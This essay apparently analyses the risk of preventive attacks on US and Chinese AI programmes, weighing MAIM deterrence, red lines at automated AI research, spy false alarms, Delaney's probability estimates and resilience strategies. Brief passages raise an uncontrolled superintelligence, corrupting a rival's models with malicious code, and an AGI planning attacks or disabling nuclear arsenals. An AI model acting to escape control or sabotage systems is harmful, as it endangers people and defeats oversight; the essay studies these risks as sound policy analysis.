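Work on more than $100 billion of AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued despite the attacks, and the first part of the Stargate campus in the Emirates was due to deliver computing power by the end of 2026. But the Emirates is considering spreading the rest of the campus across the country instead of building it on one site of 26 square kilometres. Officials have also discussed underground halls and defences against drones. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, told EnterpriseAM that data centres are "soft targets" and that hardening them is expensive.

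Iraq dispersed its nuclear work after Osirak in much the same way. If AI developers do likewise, the first attack on an AI programme may be the easiest, because later ones will have to cover more and better-protected sites. This pattern also suggests that governments will find it hard to follow Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's advice to leave AI facilities somewhat exposed, at least once someone has bombed one.

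### What outsiders can see

Large data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI uses satellite images and building permits to track 86 sites that together hold an estimated 44 percent of the world's AI computing power. It estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 7 percent of the capacity of the largest American one. Intelligence agencies can presumably see more.

Even so, they might miss some of the hardware. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with smuggling of more than $3 billion worth of chips. At $25,000 each, that sum would buy about 120,000 chips, more than the largest AI data centre held in September 2024, though the true number is probably lower because servers contain other parts. Wildeford and Delaney say developers may also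 learn to spread training across many smaller sites or put data centres underground, either of which would make the work harder to find.

A government could count all of a rival's chips and still not know what the rival was using them for. The rival could use the same building to train a new model, run an old one for customers or do AI research, and it would look much the same from above. In Iran, inspectors could measure how far the uranium had been enriched. Nobody has an equally good measure of how close a model is to superintelligence, and a foreign government would usually have to rely on spies, intercepted messages or the developer's own claims.

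False alarms would be a serious problem even for good spies. Suppose one of a rival's ten large projects has crossed a red line. The spies recognise a real crossing nine times in ten, but they wrongly suspect one in ten of the harmless projects. On average they will report 0.9 real crossings and 0.9 false ones, so half their alarms will be false. With a hundred projects and only one crossing, more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

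### Automation by degrees

The MAIM paper proposes a red line at the intelligence recursion. Abecassis quotes Hendrycks's example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which Hendrycks thinks rivals could detect and disrupt.

AI companies are approaching this line gradually. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervise this work, and the company used its own models to make the ratings. But in November, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reported that none of the six models tested on real tasks from Epoch's own work, including the new Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, had met its standard for employees.

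A rival that wanted to act on Anthropic's figure would have to decide what percentage was too much. If AI did a share *a* of a laboratory's work instantly, and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would go 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. That is about 1.35 times as fast with 26 percent automated, 10 times at 90 percent and 100 times at 99 percent. Real research would speed up less, because AI also takes time and experiments have to run. But the example offers a reason for Hendrycks and Khoja to put the line near full automation, where most of the acceleration comes. The line would be hard to monitor, because an outsider could easily mistake 99 percent for 90, even though research in this example is ten times as fast at 99.

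Abecassis argues that such a line comes too late, because it leaves very little distance between a use that rivals accept, such as AI that writes software on its own, and one that could give its owner a decisive advantage. Drawing the line earlier would not solve the problem, he says, because AI abilities tend to improve together. A company that trained a better programming model for its customers would probably also make it better at AI research. Even developers can't predict exactly what a new model will do, and they often make it more capable after training by giving it better tools.

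He worries, as do Wildeford and Delaney, about "salami slicing", in which a state advances in steps too small to justify an attack. A rise from 26 to 30 percent would hardly be grounds for a strike, and neither would the next rise. Small steps could keep the peace, as in Powell's model, or they could lead the rival to react only after the last step.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, another critic, Jason Ross Arnold, argues that poor visibility and sudden jumps in ability could catch states off guard and make the rivalry less stable. If progress is smooth, as the objection about small steps assumes, a rival may never find a good moment to act, but if it comes in jumps, the rival may miss the moment. A government would have to prepare for both because it would not know beforehand which to expect.

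### Ambiguous threats and inspections

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a red line does not have to be precise. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not specified how destructive, yet nobody has taken down the American power grid. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable" and still affect how people behave. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that some thresholds, such as "AGI", are too vague to be useful, but think governments could start with an approximate line and clarify it by talking to each other.

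These examples show that a state can deter others without saying exactly when it will respond. They are less helpful on detection. The United States would notice at once if an attack shut down the power grid, but a rival might not notice a recursion until it was over. In law, courts decide what was reasonable after hearing evidence from both sides, but two hostile governments would have no such court. Wildeford and Delaney also warn that the United States might mistake a real Chinese threat for a bluff.

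A vague red line could still restrain a cautious government, which would avoid anything that might cross it. But a government that thought its rival was bluffing, or a company that wanted to release its next model, might take the vagueness as permission to carry on.

Hendrycks and Khoja propose inspections to address the problem of visibility. Governments could verify where advanced chips are and use AI tools to help inspect data centres, so that they no longer had to rely on spying. If a recursion turned out to come too close to superintelligence to be a useful red line, these checks would let states set an earlier one with a wider safety margin. They say states will not rush to build an inspection system without a strong reason, and that the threat of sabotage would give them one.

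Abecassis considers this circular. A state is supposed to threaten an attack if its rival crosses a line, but it can't tell whether the rival has crossed it without the inspections that the threat is meant to produce. It could avoid this problem by threatening targets with no clear connection to dangerous AI, such as ordinary data centres, but he thinks states would resist this as blackmail. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can begin with each state's own spies and weapons and add inspections later, which partly answers the objection. That would work best for large sites, which outsiders can already find, and worst for small or scattered ones.

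They also suggest that a rival that hardens its AI facilities and refuses inspections, even after some milder attacks, will have confirmed its hostile intentions. This would be a dangerous rule, because a frightened state would protect itself in the same way as an aggressive one. The Emirates is considering underground data centres because Iran bombed the Gulf, and nobody takes that as a bid for world domination. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States makes its AI work hard for rivals to understand, so that rivals do not know where or when to strike. They call it risky, but a government could choose it purely for defence.

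In an essay for MIRI, Abecassis proposes earlier red lines based on activities a rival can observe, such as making the most advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in one place. Hendrycks and Khoja would allow similar early lines, but they want to manage the most advanced AI work, while he wants to stop it altogether. Other governments could check compliance with such limits much more reliably than they could measure the share of research led by AI, and they would have more time to respond to a violation. But the limits would also cover chips meant for medicine, business and ordinary software, and Abecassis accepts that they would delay some of AI's benefits. A state that attacked over a breach would be bombing a chip factory or data centre that might never have produced anything dangerous.

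## How likely an attack is between the United States and China

No nuclear power has openly struck another's weapons programme in peacetime, so there is no past rate of attack to apply to American and Chinese data centres. Analysts have instead split the question into parts and judged each one. Some of their answers concern a war and others a delay that hackers might cause without military force, so they disagree less than they appear to.

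### An attack to keep a monopoly

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2025), RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash examined three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action could lead to war. They judged war unlikely, but thought a state more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, applies the comparison to preventive attacks in general, including strikes that do not lead to war.

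Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, quotes the four variables in their framework:

- what the expected shift in power would be like, for example how large and how sudden;
- how well the various kinds of attack would work;
- what each would cost;
- whether leaders think conflict with the rival is bound to come, either as war or as excessive demands once the rival is stronger.

A government that expects a rival's AGI to leave it much weaker might still not attack if it thinks it can live with the stronger state's demands. Britain, for example, did not attack the United States as American power grew.

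Burdette and Demelash find that an attack is most likely when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and a decisive military advantage, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last. An attack would be less likely if businesses and armed forces adopted AI slowly.

A state with AGI would probably be more tempted to attack than a state without it. Its leaders would know what the system could do, while their rivals would still be guessing. They might use it to plan the attack and weaken the retaliation. The rival's programme would probably be smaller, with fewer sites to destroy. A state without AGI would be attacking a stronger opponent, and it could copy or steal the system instead.

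The nuclear record mostly fits this pattern. Israel, which has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, was preserving a regional monopoly when it bombed Iraq, Syria and Iran. When only the United States had atomic bombs, the Soviet Union spied on American laboratories instead of attacking them, although its bombers could hardly have reached them anyway. It tested its own bomb in 1949. But the United States also let its monopoly end without a war, so the pattern suggests only which attack is more likely, and both may be improbable.

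A monopoly on AGI also reduces the need to attack, because a state that expects its lead to keep growing can wait. The temptation to attack is greatest when the lead is large enough to make an attack look safe but the state's leaders don't expect the lead to last, for instance because the rival is about to steal the model.

In most accounts of MAIM, by contrast, the lagging state attacks the leader. If the leader is the United States, China would have trouble doing this openly. Delaney notes that China does not seem able to fire its long-range missiles, the DF-41 and DF-5B, in a way that Americans would know was non-nuclear. A missile aimed at a data centre in Texas could look like the start of a nuclear war until it landed. The United States could use bombers and ship-launched cruise missiles, and it has often fired such missiles at other countries, armed with conventional warheads. An American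 attack on China to protect a breakthrough may therefore be at least as likely as a Chinese attack to prevent one.

### What the 25 percent estimate measures

Delaney gives the most explicit estimate. He thinks there is a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to disempower it almost totally, meaning that the Communist Party would lose power or China would stop being a great power. If so, he sees a 60 percent chance that China attacks and delays American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he sees a 60 percent chance that the United States backs down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that all three happen.

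He describes the result, 25 percent, as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by at least six months. By his definitions, however, the delay happens before the United States decides whether to back down, so its probability is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent covers only cases in which Washington then backs down. In the remaining 17 percent, which matter most for the risk of war, China has done serious damage and Washington refuses to stop.

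The 17 percent includes delay caused by hacking alone, so even that figure is not a probability of war. Delaney lists possible attacks in order, starting with hacking, then cutting cables, killing researchers and firing missiles. The last is nuclear explosions high above the United States, which would destroy electronics across much of the country. He thinks the attacks further down the list are much less likely.

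Hackers would find it hard to cause a six-month delay, though. If a programme's computing power grows 2.5-fold a year, an attacker would have to destroy about 37 percent of it to set the programme back that far. Hackers might do better by corrupting models than by breaking chips. Delaney also suggests that China could claim to have planted malicious code in American systems, whether or not it had, so that the United States no longer trusted its own AI with military work. Still, 60 percent looks high unless China is willing to use force as well.

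Delaney multiplies the figures on the assumption that the three claims are "largely independent". He doesn't need that assumption, because each later figure is already conditional on the earlier claims being true, and conditional probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the claims are independent. The result still depends on whether his figures account for the connections between the claims. He notes, for example, that China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

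Suppose American leaders are equally likely to be cautious or defiant, and that cautious leaders back down 90 percent of the time and defiant ones 30 percent. If China can tell them apart, it might attack 90 percent of the time when they are cautious and 30 percent when they are defiant. Each step still has an average probability of 60 percent. But China attacks and the United States backs down in 45 percent of cases, compared with 36 percent if the two steps were independent. This raises Delaney's total to about 32 percent.

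Another connection between the inputs lowers the total. If both governments are convinced that superintelligence will be decisive, China has more reason to attack and the United States has less reason to back down. Suppose that in this case China attacks 90 percent of the time and the United States would back down 30 percent of the time, and that when neither is convinced the figures are 30 and 90 percent. The total then falls to about 19 percent. Modest changes to his inputs matter even more. Lowering all three by ten points gives 15 percent, and raising them by ten points gives 39 percent.

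### An illustration for an open strike

An open military strike is a much narrower event than a six-month delay. The table applies the five premises to a strike by one of the two countries on the other's AI programme, outside an existing war and before anyone has built superintelligence. The inputs are invented, and each assumes that the premises above it hold.

| The attacker | Low | High | What the historical record says about it |
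|---|---|---|---|
| believes the programme gravely threatens it | 0.5 | 0.8 | Very little |
| believes this in time | 0.5 | 0.8 | Very little |
| expects enough delay | 0.4 | 0.7 | Something, from past strikes |
| expects to bear the retaliation | 0.1 | 0.4 | Something, from attacks considered and rejected |
| sees no cheaper way | 0.5 | 0.7 | Something, from what governments did instead |
| **All five** | **0.5%** | **12.5%** | |

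The high result is 25 times the low one, even though no input is clearly unreasonable. The retaliation input contributes most to the gap. Raising it alone from 0.1 to 0.4 would raise the low result from 0.5 to 2 percent.

Past cases can narrow the range a little. A government that seriously considers an attack has presumably accepted that it faces a grave threat and still has time to act. The chance that it then attacks is the product of the other three inputs, which is 2 percent in the low column and about 20 percent in the high one. Governments attacked in two of the nine peacetime cases that Fuhrmann lists, or 22 percent, and none of the targets had nuclear weapons. The high column therefore implies that a government would be almost as willing to attack a country with hundreds or thousands of nuclear warheads as to attack Iraq or Syria, which could be right only if fear of superintelligence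 cancelled out most of the fear of nuclear retaliation.

The three peacetime cases with nuclear-armed targets are less informative. None ended in an attack, but that outcome had about an even chance if the true probability of attack was 20 percent in each case, and a 94 percent chance if it was 2 percent. These cases therefore favour the low column by less than two to one.

Nuclear history offers almost no evidence on whether leaders will believe in the danger of superintelligence soon enough. Both governments' public statements suggest that they are not close to believing in it now, but that could change within a year of a breakthrough. Using the high values for belief and timing and the low values for everything else gives 1.3 percent. A figure of about that size is easier to defend than 12.5 percent because it allows for great alarm about AI but assumes that leaders will still fear nuclear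 war. It would be too low if they came to think that a rival's superintelligence meant certain ruin.

### What would change the odds

Researchers can test the theory of preventive war in a laboratory, at least with small stakes. Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022), in *Preventive Wars*, had people play a two-stage bargaining game much like the earlier worked example, with the rising power making the offer in both stages. Players fought fewer preventive wars when the shift in power was smaller and when the rising power could bind itself to a future offer. Wars almost disappeared when fighting was very costly and the rising power's first offer was large enough.

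The result about costs is encouraging for two nuclear powers, but it depends on a generous offer. In an AI race, the nearest equivalent to such an offer would be the leader sharing models or chips before its rival became desperate. Players also fought less when they could communicate or met repeatedly, which gives some support to the US–China dialogue on AI. But no player risked being killed, so the experiment tests the theory's logic better than it predicts how frightened leaders would behave.

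Delaney says that beating China to superintelligence by a week would not give the United States supremacy. If Chinese systems stayed nearly as good as American ones, China would have little reason to attack. A larger lead would frighten China more, but it might also leave China less able to respond. The most dangerous lead is probably one that is growing fast while China can still disrupt it.

If Chinese spies could go on stealing American models well into an intelligence recursion, China might never fall far enough behind to need an attack. Delaney notes that the main weakness of this plan is that China has fewer chips, so it might not keep up even with the same models. American efforts to secure models and restrict chips protect the American lead, but they also close off China's alternatives to an attack, a drawback that supporters of these efforts seldom consider.

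*A war over Taiwan.* Delaney thinks attacks on American soil would seem less outlandish if the two countries were already fighting over Taiwan. This fits the nuclear record, in which most attacks took place during wars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is a 10 percent chance of such a war during the critical years, a 10 percent chance of a strike on either side's AI programme if the war happens, and a 0.5 percent chance if it doesn't. The total chance of a strike is then 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.45 percent, and about 70 percent of it comes from the war.

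Even at war, the two countries might show restraint. When American and Chinese troops fought each other in Korea, Washington kept its bombers out of China. A war over Taiwan could damage American AI without any strike on a data centre, because Taiwan's factories make most of the world's best chips. If China blockaded the island, American officials might not be able to tell whether it also meant to slow their AI programme.

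*Russia as the attacker.* Like Hendrycks and Khoja, Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason than China to attack American AI, because it can't otherwise compete. It also has a nuclear arsenal about as large as America's. But to avoid being dominated, Russia would have to stop both leading programmes, the American and the Chinese. Damaging only the American one would give China the lead, though Moscow might accept that because the two governments are on good terms. Russia could also rely on Chinese models, some of which anyone can download. These options make an attack less likely than Russia's weakness in AI would suggest, but they would matter less if Moscow mainly feared that somebody would lose control of a superintelligence.

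Delaney doubts that an early superintelligence could neutralise a nuclear arsenal before the owner noticed. Governments can make command systems hard to hack by keeping them off outside networks. A swarm of miniature drones could try to block missile launchers with small explosions, but he thinks it would probably miss enough launchers to leave dozens of usable warheads. If leaders share this doubt, both sides are less likely to attack, because the state that is behind has less to fear from its rival's AGI and the state with AGI can't safely bomb its rival to stay ahead. The risk would rise again if the leading state trusted its AGI's prediction that retaliation could be stopped.

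Leaders may also be unsure how large or how close the danger is. According to RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, this uncertainty might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, but it might also discourage leaders from taking great risks.

In the "Two Moonshots" exercise, run by Predd and colleagues at RAND, participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had, which in turn depended on how they defined AGI. Those who thought the first state to build it would gain a lasting edge wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. A more aggressive response need not be an attack, and people in an exercise do not have to live with the results. But the exercise suggests that disagreement over how to define AGI could affect a president's choices,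 and that the most alarmed officials would also be the most eager to skip the reviews that might catch a mistake.

### Why sabotage may be more common than war

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) presents a game-theory model that predicts a good deal of sabotage. The model begins with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither did. Suppose, for example, that the United States and China each score 3 if they leave each other alone and 1 if both sabotage. If only one sabotages, it scores 4 and its victim scores 0. Sabotage scores higher against a peaceful rival (4 instead of 3) and against a hostile one (1 instead of 0), so both choose it and each ends up with 1.

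In Root's version, cooperation gives the highest economic growth, but the two countries end up sabotaging each other. The model becomes less stable when it includes new "wonder weapons", repeated rounds or the possibility of pre-emptive strikes. When it includes dangers that threaten both countries, such as misuse or loss of control, cooperation against the spread of AGI becomes possible.

Repeated rounds made things worse in Root's model but made players in the laboratory more peaceful. The two results may be compatible. Players who expect to meet the same opponent again have a reason to build trust, which a state lacks if it expects a wonder weapon to settle the rivalry for good.

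The results of such models also depend on the assumptions built into them. If retaliation for sabotage would do a state more harm than the sabotage would do it good, the dilemma disappears. American and Chinese hackers have spied on each other for decades, but neither government is publicly known to have wrecked the other's AI work. Either the two governments do not yet value a lead in AI as highly as the model assumes, or they expect sabotage to hurt them more than it assumes.

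### Three policies for avoiding an attack

MAIM, RAND's "Rideout" strategy and Mazarr's proposal of mutual restraint all aim to keep an AI race from ending in disaster, but they give opposite advice on whether a country should leave its own AI programme open to attack.

MAIM deters only if sabotage would work, which is why Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) want AI facilities to stay somewhat exposed. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) criticised the plan in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. In a later summary of their objections, Mazarr says the threat isn't believable because neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. He adds that a state that reached superintelligence before being attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat gives a state that is already advancing quickly a reason to go faster.

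Having hundreds of targets to hit is a strong objection to a plan to stop AI altogether by bombing, but a weaker one to a plan that begins with hacking or that hits a few of the largest sites to win time for talks.

Mazarr proposes an alternative called "Resilient Equilibrium", in which the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for promises to be enough, so he adds better intelligence on the rival's progress, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and above all resilience. Resilience includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities, and preparing the rest of society for attacks that use AI. He argues that the nuclear peace of the Cold War rested on each side's ability to survive a first strike and hit back, and that MAIM reverses this by making the first strike a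 routine threat.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also put resilience first. They want the United States to protect its AI industry from disruption and to develop ways to counter new weapons a rival might build with AI. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whoever is ahead and to keep American leaders' options open, rather than to win or slow the race.

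| | MAIM | Resilient Equilibrium | Rideout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main way of preventing an attack | Discourage the bid for dominance that would provoke one | Promises, and defences that make an attack pointless | Defences, and the ability to cope with a rival's AGI |
| AI facilities | Somewhat exposed | Hidden, dispersed and defended | Protected against disruption |
| Pace of AI | Slower, if the threat works | Fast enough to keep up | Not restricted |
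| Main weakness | A mistaken alarm could start a conflict | Promises are hard to trust in a crisis | Does nothing to stop an uncontrolled superintelligence |

Resilience weakens two of the five premises. The same effort by an attacker delays a dispersed and hardened programme less, and a country that can withstand a rival's new weapons has less reason to fear the rival's AGI. Neither effect depends on trust between the countries. Kreps and colleagues report that Mueller sorts ways of averting an attack into protection, threats of retaliation and reassurance. He thinks it is hard to make threats of retaliation convincing when the attack is covert, because the victim may not be able to prove who did it. Protection works even when the attacker is unknown.

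Hardening takes years, though, and a rival can watch it happen. If China expected American data centres to be safe from attack in three years, it would face the commitment problem again. It would have to attack before then or lose its last means of stopping an American superintelligence. A country that wanted to harden its AI programme without provoking an attack would have to offer its rival something to make up for that loss, such as inspections or a share of the technology.

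Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the same collection by Kreps and colleagues, doubt that ordinary arms control can supply it. Military and civilian AI are often the same, so inspectors would have to look into each country's military and commercial secrets. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies that would make military systems recognisable, for instance by requiring special hardware or watermarks. Companies would have a commercial reason to join, since the cartel could shut non-members out of valuable markets. The cartel might calm fears about particular weapons, but it would do little about a civilian model powerful enough to threaten a rival by itself.

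The best policy also depends on judgements unrelated to deterrence. Delaney compares a nuclear war, a joint slowdown forced by the threat of sabotage, and an American race to superintelligence that China does not resist. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the race has a 50 percent chance of producing a superintelligence that people can control, and that the time gained by a slowdown raises this to 70 percent. Suppose also that an American values a future shared with China at 80 percent of one led by the United States, and values a nuclear war or a loss of control at zero. The slowdown is then worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the race 0.5, so the American should prefer the threat of sabotage only if its risk of causing nuclear war is below about 11 percent.

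Delaney concludes from this comparison that people who prefer MAIM should want American laboratories to have less than the strongest available cybersecurity, so that China can see what they are doing and need not resort to missiles. Those who prefer the race should want hardened data centres and a firm threat of severe retaliation. Research into verifying an agreement and keeping advanced AI under control makes sense for both groups.

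He also suggests that supporters of MAIM should make China more aware of the dangers of racing to superintelligence. Burdette and Demelash's findings imply that doing so could make an attack more likely, because the odds are highest when leaders believe that AGI will be decisive. Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they explain how powerful AI may become, they could frighten leaders into attacking, but if they keep quiet, leaders may first learn of the danger when little time is left to negotiate.
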